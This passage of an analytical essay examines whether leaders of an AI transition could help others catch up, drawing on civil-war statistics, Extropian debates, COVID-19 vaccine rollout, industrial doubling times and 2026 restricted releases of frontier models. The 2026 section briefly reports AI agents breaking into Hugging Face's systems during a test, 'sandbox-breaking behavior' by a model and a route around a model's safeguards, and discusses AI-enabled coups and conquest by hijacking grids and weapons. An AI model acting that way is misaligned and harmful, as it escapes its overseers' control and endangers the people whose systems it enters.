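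The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Cederman and colleagues extended the data back to 1946, the odds of war for a group with half or twice the average output were only about 1.4 times as high as for a group at the average. The wealth figures come from a single year, and the effect appears in wars over territory but not in wars over who controls the national government. The association doesn't prove that inequality causes war, although it held without the groups already fighting in 1990.

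These figures are a poor guide to the effects of a gap in intelligence. The poorest group in the main analysis had about a sixth of its country's average output, and the richest had a little over three times the average. But if capability doubles every month, a one-year lead makes the leader 4,096 times as capable as its rival. At that ratio, the formula multiplies the odds of conflict by a 53-digit number, so it shouldn't be used this far outside its range.

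Rebels also need some hope of winning. In one version of Cederman and colleagues' analysis, the risk of rebellion is highest when a group makes up about 37% of the combined population of itself and the groups in power, and it falls for much smaller groups. If the same applies to differences in intelligence, people who are hopelessly outmatched would seldom revolt, and a very large gap might be more peaceful than a moderate one. That peace would depend on their weakness, and they might be badly treated.

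Rebels would also stand to gain something different. A group that wins territory can govern it, tax it and sell its oil. People who captured a data centre might be unable to run the superintelligence inside it, and they couldn't divide its intelligence among themselves as they could land.

The study also provides little evidence about suddenness, because it measures how unequal groups already were and assumes that their relative wealth changed slowly. Powell shows that rapid shifts in power can cause coups and civil wars by the same mechanism that causes wars between states. People who expect an elite to be too powerful to overthrow next year have a reason to revolt this year, even if the two groups are still almost equal.

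## Why help can arrive late: vaccines, factories and computing power

People who would otherwise expect to fall permanently behind have less reason to revolt if they expect the leaders to help them catch up in time. The physical-constraints objection to claim 3 is that the leaders might be unable to do so even if they are willing.

### Moving matter, on the Extropians list

In May 2002 Robert Bradbury, known for designing hypothetical computers the size of a solar system, told the Extropians that even the smartest AIs "canna trump the laws o physics". They would still need time to lift material away from planets and energy to move it around the solar system. He concluded that humanity would have at least a thousand years or so to adapt, and that a hard takeoff was therefore questionable, at least in the physical world. In July 2001 a subscriber signing as Robert, apparently Bradbury, had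 already written that such work would take time "even when you have stars to burn".

Bradbury was discussing how fast a superintelligence could rebuild its surroundings. His point also applies to leaders who want to help, because the equipment people need is made of matter that someone has to shape and move. But his estimate of a thousand years doesn't apply here, because equipping everyone on Earth is a far smaller job than taking planets apart, and matter isn't scarce. One per cent of the Earth's mass, shared among ten billion people, comes to about six billion tonnes each. (Bradbury's figure for this was a hundred times too high.) A container ship crosses the Pacific in a few weeks and a cargo plane in a day, so help could physically arrive within weeks if enough of the right machines already existed.

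Corbin (2002) objected that in some likely scenarios people wouldn't have "a thousand minutes" (less than 17 hours), and asked why a superintelligent AI couldn't transform the Earth's surface within days or weeks. Leitl accepted that there are "kinetic limits to the rate of growth" but thought exponential growth would soon make them seem unimportant. Machines that began with small, easily reached rocks could multiply until they dimmed the Sun not many years later.

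They also disagreed about design. Bradbury pointed out that atoms can fill a cubic nanometre in about 10¹⁴⁸ ways, and that no AI could explore more than a tiny fraction of them in a few days. Leitl replied that a design can be very useful without being optimal, and that the constraints on it nearly determine the solution. Leitl's argument is stronger, since engineers build bridges without searching every arrangement of steel. However, a designer who hasn't searched everything may have missed a flaw, so someone still has to test the result.

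Sandberg had come closer to the question of willing leaders in February 1998. He modelled N groups whose capabilities Y₁, Y₂ and so on grow by themselves and also through sharing:

Yₙ′ = kYₙ + l(ΣYᵢ − NmYₙ)

Here k is the growth rate, l is how strongly the groups share, and m is how much the giver loses by sharing. The difference between any two groups grows at the rate k − lmN. If the giver loses nothing, m is zero and the difference grows at the full rate k, however much the leaders share. Sandberg concluded that "just helping others" won't close the gap and that the leaders would also have to slow down.

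This is true of the absolute gap but not of the ratio. Suppose one group is a hundred times as capable as another, each would double its capability in ten years on its own, and l is 0.05 a year. The table shows their positions after ten years if the giver loses nothing by sharing (m = 0), as with published ideas, and if the giver loses what the recipient gains (m = 1), as with machines.

| | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio |
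|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| After ten years of free sharing | 373 | 175 | 198 | 2.1 |
| After ten years of giving machines away | 137 | 65 | 73 | 2.1 |

With free sharing, the difference doubles while the ratio falls from 100 to about 2. Most people in the follower's position would consider that a great help. How fast the ratio falls depends on l and the number of groups, whether or not sharing is free. Sandberg treated l as a constant, but for physical goods it has an upper limit that greater willingness to share can't raise.

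### Two days to design, eleven months to authorise

Many governments and companies badly wanted COVID-19 vaccines quickly, but it still took time to design, test, produce and distribute each one, and to persuade people to accept it.

Chinese scientists made the genome of the COVID-19 virus public on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the genetic sequence for their vaccine. They could move that fast only because researchers had spent years studying related viruses and learning how to deliver messenger RNA into cells. The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, a trial with about 30,000 volunteers began on 27 July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. That was 342 days after the genome was published, and a superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened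 the wait by only two days.

Most of the remaining time went on testing, which is hard to speed up by thinking. Volunteers in the large trial had two injections four weeks apart, and the researchers counted infections from two weeks after the second. They then had to wait until enough people fell ill. The final analysis included 196 cases of COVID-19, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Even with unlimited volunteers, the trial would have needed at least six weeks to produce its main result, and the first result actually took sixteen weeks.

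People could have shortened the other ten weeks without being any cleverer. Twice as many volunteers would have roughly halved the wait for infections, at about twice the cost. Researchers could also have infected volunteers deliberately, as British scientists first did with this virus in 2021, but such trials raise ethical questions and usually involve only young, healthy people. The American government saved months by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

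A superintelligence might predict a vaccine's effects well enough to make trials unnecessary. Regulators would still want a reason to trust the predictions, and the obvious way to get one is to compare them with real trials for a while. Forethought recommends removing obstacles to applying superintelligent AI before the intelligence explosion begins, including bureaucracy that makes it needlessly difficult for governments to use advanced AI tools. This could shorten the time an application waits for review. But showing that a drug is safe after five years of use would still take five years, unless people accepted a prediction instead.

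Pfizer planned to make 100 million doses of its vaccine in 2020 but halved the target, partly because suppliers could not provide raw materials of the right quality quickly enough. Its engineers then cut the time to make a batch from about 110 days to about 60, so intelligence does help with this step. In 2021 Pfizer and its partner BioNTech made around three billion doses. At 30 millionths of a gram per dose, the RNA in all of them weighed about 90 kilograms. Production was limited less by the amount of matter available than by the small number of suppliers of the fatty particles that surround the RNA, and of factories that could mix, purify and bottle the vaccine.

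Even so, industry moved fast once the tests were over. The world took about twenty weeks to give its first billion doses, six weeks to give the second billion and four to give the third. It went from one million doses to eight billion in about a year.

### Who waited, and why

The doses went mostly to richer countries. In round figures from Our World in Data, a research group that compiled governments' statistics, the share of people with at least one dose was as follows:

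| Countries' income group | End of 2021 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Three quarters | Four fifths |
| Upper-middle | Three quarters | Four fifths |
| Lower-middle | About half | Two thirds |
| Low | Under a tenth | A third |

High-income countries had given a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine to about a third of their people by May 2021. Low-income countries reached the same level roughly two years later.

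Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented between December 2020 and December 2021. They fitted an epidemic model to each country's deaths, ran it again without vaccines, and compared the results. Using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, they estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths. They also estimated that almost 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

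These figures are estimates for a hypothetical epidemic, and the second is particularly uncertain because many poor countries record deaths badly. It is only about 3% of the first, partly because poor countries have young populations and COVID-19 kills mostly older people. If the disease had mainly killed children, the same delay would have caused far more deaths.

Limited production explained less of the delay as 2021 went on. By the end of June, the world had given about three billion vaccine doses to a population of 7.9 billion. Even a perfectly fair system could have given two doses to only 19% of people. By the end of December, the total was over nine billion, enough to give two doses to 58% of people in every country. Two doses for 40% of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries would have taken 560 million doses, or 6% of the total, but the doses that could have met this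 need had gone to people elsewhere.

Rich governments had signed contracts for the earliest doses, in some cases for several times as many as their populations needed. They also began giving boosters. In November 2021 the head of the World Health Organization complained that the number of boosters given worldwide each day was six times the number of first and second doses given in low-income countries.

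AstraZeneca's vaccine is a better test of goodwill, because the company promised to sell it without profit during the pandemic and let the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, make it for poorer countries. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for those countries, relied heavily on the institute. Then India had a terrible wave of infections in the spring of 2021, and its government stopped most exports until late in the year to protect its own citizens. People in Africa had to wait, even though the inventor was willing to share and the factory was producing doses. A superintelligence that wanted to help everyone would have the same problem if it depended on factories that somebody else controlled.

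Patents seem to have mattered less in the short run than critics often suggested. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend them, and its members agreed on a much narrower exception in June 2022. But Moderna had announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and no rival began mass-producing its vaccine soon afterward. When the South African company Afrigen tried to copy the vaccine without Moderna's help, it had a laboratory version by early 2022, months after starting, but was still far from having a factory that could make millions of doses. Afrigen mainly lacked experience and equipment. Moderna could have supplied much of the experience by sending engineers, so part of this delay was also a choice.

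Delivering the doses caused further delays. Pfizer's vaccine needed storage at about −70°C, which few rural clinics could provide. Many donated doses were close to their expiry dates, and in December 2021 alone poorer countries turned down more than 100 million, mostly for that reason. Better forecasting could have prevented much of this waste, but someone would still have had to buy the freezers and train the nurses.

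Outright refusal explains little of the early gap. Solís Arce and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance and Hesitancy in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, surveyed people in ten such countries and found that about 80% were willing to have the vaccine, compared with 65% in the United States. People who say they are willing don't always go to a clinic, and by the time supplies were plentiful, many had caught the virus, recovered and lost interest. Delay can therefore cause some refusals. Tymes had feared that bringing everyone along would fail because people would refuse, and Sandberg that money could not cure a lack of ambition, but many of those left out in this case had said a year earlier that they were willing to be vaccinated.

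### Technologies that arrive and do not spread

One epidemic might be unusual, so longer records are useful. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how technologies spread across countries over the past two centuries, from textile machinery and railways to mobile phones and the internet. They measured separately how long a technology took to reach a country and how intensively people there used it once it arrived.

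The delay before new technologies reach a country has shrunk, most of all for poor countries. But poor countries have fallen further behind rich ones in how intensively they use those technologies. Comin and Mestieri found that late arrival explained a significant part of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, while differences in use explained its growth in the twentieth.

The COVID-19 vaccines followed this pattern at high speed. The first shipment from COVAX reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, only eleven weeks after Britain gave its first dose outside a trial. But two years later, most people in low-income countries still had not had a single dose.

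Even if a superintelligence were available in every country, many people might therefore be unable to benefit from it. A hospital in the capital might use it every day while villages a hundred kilometres away have no reliable electricity. Finney had worried that laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, and Comin and Mestieri's results suggest that some societies absorb them much better than others. How intensively a country uses a technology also depends partly on its income, so a technology that made poor countries much richer might spread better than earlier ones did. We can't rule that out from the historical record, but no technology since 1820 has made poor countries richer quickly enough to stop the gap in use from growing.

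### Thirteen doublings

Suppose everyone needs a certain machine and factories have made the first million. Reaching eight billion requires an 8,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings, since 2¹³ is 8,192. This takes 13 years if the total doubles every year, or 13 months if it doubles every month. With yearly doublings, the total passes a billion only after ten years, so seven people in eight get their machine in the last three.

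Mobile phone subscriptions took a little over thirty years to grow from about a million in the mid-1980s to about eight billion by the end of the 2010s. Doses of the vaccines grew on a similar scale in one year. Existing factories could switch to making vaccine, and the active ingredient for a whole country fits in a van. Robots, power stations and data centres are much heavier, and few existing factories can switch to producing them.

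In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated how fast AI could expand heavy industry. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which might raise the workers' output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar argue that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, the whole system of robots and factories could copy itself in about a year. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. That last estimate is based on how costs have fallen in other industries and on comparisons with small organisms, some of which reproduce that quickly.

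Thirteen doublings would take 13 years with the robot factories and three months with tiny machines that copy themselves every week. The wait for help after the first superintelligence could therefore be long or short, depending on which stage industry has reached. If the tiny machines are feasible but take ten years to develop, those ten years add to the wait.

The yearly figure also assumes that everything the factories need doubles together. If robots double every year but copper or electrical transformers double only every five years, shortages will soon slow robot production. A new mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes on exploration, permits and raising money, which better planning and faster officials could shorten, and the rest goes on digging. *Total Nano Domination*, a post from the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky,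 describes how nanotechnology could plausibly automate much of its own supply chain, so its owner might not need the outside economy for energy or raw materials. That would remove one kind of delay, but the leader would also no longer need to trade with everyone else.

The Earth sets a limit on growth. It receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy from all sources. Thirteen more doublings of energy use would take nearly all of that sunlight, leaving almost none for plants. Leitl wrote in 2002 that growth on a planet's surface hits a bottleneck and that machines would have to go into space to keep growing. Helping eight billion people need not come close to the sunlight limit, but a leader that doubled energy use every month from today's world total would reach it in just over a year.

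A generous leader also has to decide when to stop building factories and start giving things away. Suppose the factories double every year if all their output goes into building more. If half the output goes to people instead, the factories grow by only 50% a year, and an 8,000-fold expansion takes about 22 years instead of 13. A leader who cares equally about everyone might therefore give away almost nothing for years in order to give much more later. Meanwhile, the people waiting would see enormous factories that belonged to somebody else and would have only a promise of future help, which in the bargaining model can fail to prevent a war. Some early help might be worth the slower growth simply because others could see it.

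### Software copies quickly, but somebody has to run it

The obvious objection is that a superintelligence's most valuable product would be software, which doesn't need factories. A one-terabyte file, large enough to hold a very big AI model, takes under 14 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the leaders published the file, anyone could have it the same day.

The file is useless without chips and electricity to run it. A leading AI chip draws roughly a kilowatt. Running one full-time for every person would take eight terawatts, more than twice the world's average electricity generation. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, enough to run one chip each for 47 million people, or 0.6% of humanity, if the data centres did nothing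 else.

But one chip can serve many users of an AI that answers questions, because each user spends most of the time reading, typing or doing something else. If a hundred people share each chip, serving everyone takes 80 gigawatts, less than double what data centres used in 2024. If a thousand share, it takes 8 gigawatts. Advice about crops, illness or the law could therefore reach almost everyone with a phone fairly soon after the leaders decided to provide it. The objection is right about this kind of help, which is worth a great deal.

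It is much weaker if help means raising people to the leaders' level, as many on the lists hoped. A researcher who directs ten thousand chips can do things that a person with a hundredth of a chip can't, even if both run the same model. Giving everyone that many would require 80 trillion chips. More efficient chips and programs would help, but the leaders would benefit from them too, so the ratio between the two users' computing power might not change.

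New chips take time as well. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began producing chips there in volume in late 2024. The most advanced factories depend on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make, and it sells a few dozen a year. Expanding the electricity supply may take even longer. The International Energy Agency reported that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, while developers can often finish a data centre in two or three. Permits and local opposition account for much of that difference, so governments could reduce it. A superintelligence could design a better chip in an afternoon, but production could not start until a factory was able to make it.

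Good advice also creates demand for goods that, unlike software, can't be copied. A farmer who learns which fertiliser to use still has to buy it, and a patient with a correct diagnosis still needs the drug. In January 2020, anyone with an internet connection could download the virus genome that Moderna used to design its vaccine, but the vaccine itself reached most people late. A leader who keeps the software secret adds another delay, but could end that delay at any time by deciding to share it.

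### The same limits on conquest

If the need for factories and power lines slows a leader who wants to help, it should also slow one who wants to conquer. Bradbury said that an AI would need time to transform the Earth, and could work quickly only "if unopposed". On 14 May, Bradbury (2002) added that because signals can't travel faster than light, a very fast mind has to be concentrated in one place, where it will consume a lot of power and produce a lot of heat. Rivals would therefore know where to look for it and what to cut off.

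Leitl thought the technology gap between the "hot spot" of a singularity and its surroundings would be so large that the hot spot "completely rules the place". This would be true of a gap in working machines. A gap in designs doesn't give the leader the same power, because a superior weapon must be tested and produced before it can be used, and until then rivals with ordinary armies are still stronger.

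However, conquering the world takes far fewer machines than helping everyone in it. Suppose a leader starts with a thousand advanced robots and needs a million to overpower everyone else, but eight billion to give each person one. The leader reaches a million after 10 doublings and eight billion after 23. If the number doubles every year, the leader could conquer the world after ten years but would need another 13 to give everyone a robot. If it doubles every month, those periods become ten months and 13 months. Faster industry therefore shortens the period when the leader can dominate everyone but can't yet help them all. It also leaves others less time to respond before that period begins, ten months instead of ten years.

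The figure of a million is invented, and the true number might be much lower. A leader might need hardly any new machines if it could take over existing ones by breaking into power grids and weapons systems or persuading the people who run them. There are fewer such shortcuts for helping everyone, since hacking into hospitals doesn't add to their number. Physical limits therefore protect better against an army of robots than against a leader that works through existing computers and people.

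Leaders might try to use the waiting time to make themselves safe. In 1998 Sandberg thought they might race ahead until nothing the others did could hurt them, but he doubted they could know beforehand how far they would have to go, since the others would be learning from them. He wrote that spending money on goodwill would help, but somebody in a remote place might still be building a terrible weapon from fairly old technology. The risk of such an attack grows with the wait. If it is 2% a year, it is a little over 2% over 13 months and about 23% over 13 years.

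## Restricted access to the strongest AI models in 2026

A company can copy a trained AI model in minutes, whereas robots for everyone would have to be built in factories. In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each trained a model it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. Neither model was a superintelligence, and users with early access were probably only months ahead of everyone else. The releases are still a useful small example of unequal early access, because both companies published who would get what and why.

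### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon to people who would misuse them, and it didn't yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

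Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Everyone else had to use older models, as there was no safer version of Mythos Preview. Besides finding security flaws, it was a general-purpose model and, according to Anthropic, had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tests. A small firm that wrote accounting software, for example, could not use it for ordinary programming.

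Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. Even if Anthropic had released the model to the public, many people could not have afforded it at that price.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on any one of most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported participants. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and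 software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the total was only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

By 12 June, less than ten weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

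### The American government's order

The general release lasted only days. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the order did not specify the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration it had seen, the method exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic cleared to release Claude Mythos 5 to over 100 US institutions*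 says the exact reasons for the order were unclear, though most reports traced it to a warning from the chief executive of Amazon, a launch partner.

Two weeks later the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again. MeriTalk reported that it lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the work done in between as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

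Access to Mythos then widened in stages. In August, Anthropic let more defenders use Mythos 5 through security companies and its own code-scanning product. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also mentions a fund of $35 million in Claude credits to help open-source developers repair their software. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply for the one that suited their work.

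On 9 November, anyone could use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the April price. When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing suggested this would happen about 55% less often than with the previous version.

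By then, the public version, Fable, was almost as good as the restricted one, Mythos, for most purposes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. In seven months, the restriction on public access had narrowed from an entire model to particular kinds of work.

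### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a limited version of its model, Astra, to the public almost from the start. In early August, before the release, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

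The company was cautious because criminals might use the model, or the model might itself take actions that nobody had authorised. During a test that summer, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made the second risk a practical concern. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to improve its controls.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow within days. Free ChatGPT users were not included. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explained that the general version could review and repair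 code but would refuse to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Only a small group of testers had access to the advanced cyber abilities at first.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the access levels above the public one. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security research. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors how they use the models and requires them to attest that their work is legitimate.

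For the most sensitive work, Blue access was hardly different from ordinary access. In August OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialised model available through Red completed 95%. Results were similar for the specialised model's successor, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November. In a test reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), Astra with Blue access refused every task and GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. OpenAI made the new model available only to selected Red customers and said it would widen access over time.

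| From (2026) | Restricted model | Who could use it | What the public had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Older Claude models |
| Early June | Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners | Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 | No customers, then over 100 American institutions | Older Claude models until 1 July |
| 3 September | Astra with advanced cyber abilities | A small group of testers | A limited Astra, for paying customers |
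| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | The limited Astra |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Fable 5.2 |

### How far ahead the leaders were

Access to restricted models matters less if outsiders can soon get something equally good. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimated that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If capability doubled every four months, a lead of four to seven months would make the leading models 2 to 3.4 times as capable as the open ones.

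Competition among the companies suggests a similar figure. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, and less than five months after Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI is only one company, and the two models were not put through a common test, but the companies described very similar abilities.

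These estimates compare models that outsiders can examine, so they miss models that companies use only internally. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before it announced the model. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before the first customers received Astra itself. If a company's internal model is three months ahead of its best released model, an open model that is four months behind the released model is seven months behind the internal one.

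The internal models also matter most for the claim that faster transitions produce larger leads, because only the company that built them can use them to develop their successors. METR's evidence that Anthropic was speeding up was clearest when it included internal models.

A gap in months also doesn't measure what each person can do. Many people who could download an open model lack the chips to run it well, so they are further behind than the model is. But anyone with enough skill can remove an open model's safeguards, and a four-month-old model that attempts a task may be more useful than a better one that refuses it. For the small set of tasks that Astra refuses, an attacker using an open model without safeguards could be ahead of a paying OpenAI customer.

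### Time to repair software

The case for restricting access is that defenders need time. A model that helps an attacker break into a program also helps the program's owner find and fix the flaw. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while the owner has to check it, write a fix and get everyone to install it.

Suppose a repair takes two months. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker has two months to strike. If the owner gets it four months early, the repair is finished two months before the attacker gets the model. If the repair takes six months, a four-month head start is too short to prevent an attack, but it reduces the time the attacker has to strike from six months to two.

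Anthropic reported in June that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, about 200 each, and that verifying and repairing them now took longer than finding them. A partner that could repair five a week would need 40 weeks, longer than the lead measured by either Epoch AI or the UK institute. A web browser can update itself on most computers within days, but a hospital may depend on an old machine whose manufacturer no longer issues repairs. Early access does little for that hospital unless somebody also pays to replace the machine.

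Firefox gives some idea of how well the head start has worked. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, said his team had worked with Anthropic all year and that each round left fewer and subtler flaws. He also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws. In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Defenders had evidently made progress, but after a year of early access, better models could still find more flaws. Defenders will probably need a new head start with each generation of models.

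The companies also have commercial reasons to describe restricted access as valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. The danger can still be real, and both companies responded to it at some expense to themselves. OpenAI delayed Astra, and Anthropic gave away a great deal of free use. But outsiders have to rely for much of the evidence on companies that sell protection against the danger.

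In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders outside the favoured groups were getting frequent refusals from the leading models. After the release of GPT-6 Cyber, some researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers who used open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may not know to apply.

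Their complaint is a good argument for faster vetting and wider access for defenders, but a weaker one for releasing the strongest models without safeguards. That would also give those models to attackers, who now have to use ones several months old.

### Who decides

The case against restricting access is that somebody has to choose who gets it, and that power may be more dangerous than the misuse that restriction prevents. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought gave the most detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, people who tried to seize a country needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they could be defeated if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do that work, a small group that controls the systems needs fewer people to cooperate.

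Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to gain such control. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with machines that obey him personally. A company's leaders might hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that the army later buys. Or a few people might have exclusive access to abilities that help in a coup, such as strategic planning, weapons design and cyberattack. They recommend that several independent groups have access to powerful systems, so that each can watch the others.

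Exclusive access is the danger that most resembles what happened in 2026. Anthropic shared Mythos with companies that compete with it, and the UK AI Security Institute and METR tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. These are real checks, and a company planning a coup would be unlikely to welcome them. But Anthropic chose the participants and set the conditions, and partners who could use one model were not guaranteed access to the next. There is no sign that anyone used Mythos or Astra to try to seize power, and skill at breaking into computers would not be enough to run a country. The argument is about later models, for which these programmes may set a precedent.

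Restricting access can also move power from companies to a government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) argued in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, but the June order took a product away from people around the world, and Anthropic learned of it only on the day it had to comply.

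American institutions got Mythos 5 back before anyone abroad got Fable 5, although Fable was the safer version. This is what one would expect if governments put their own citizens first, which was the weakness in Hughes's proposal for democratic control. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationalities. If they do, a person's nationality could limit her access to AI more than her conduct does.

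### How those outside responded

Governments treated access as something to bargain over. Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, described a June dispute among the large democracies over who could use the strongest systems, on what conditions, and whether a government could cut off access. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* covered a report warning of growing dependence on private companies for security. An ally that relies on an American model is exposed to decisions by both the company and the US government.

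One response is for countries to build their own models. India approved a national AI programme worth over 100 billion rupees in March 2024, and the European Commission said in February 2025 that it wanted to put €20 billion into very large computing centres. Both plans came before Mythos, so its restricted release can't have caused them. But the June order strengthened the case for them, because customers abroad lost access to a model overnight.

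Anthropic accuses some developers of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. This doesn't require stealing the model itself. Restricting access to the strongest model may therefore also slow the spread of weaker ones, partly because fewer people can get its answers to copy.

Everyone else relies heavily on open models from China to catch up, and those releases may not continue. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China, like the United States, was tightening its control over advanced models. If Beijing stopped its companies from releasing open models, a country without a leading AI company could fall much more than four to seven months behind.

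After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a series of talks, Axios reported. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". After an accident, the channel could let one government explain that it had not ordered an attack. It doesn't give either side access to the other's models, so it doesn't directly reduce either side's lead.

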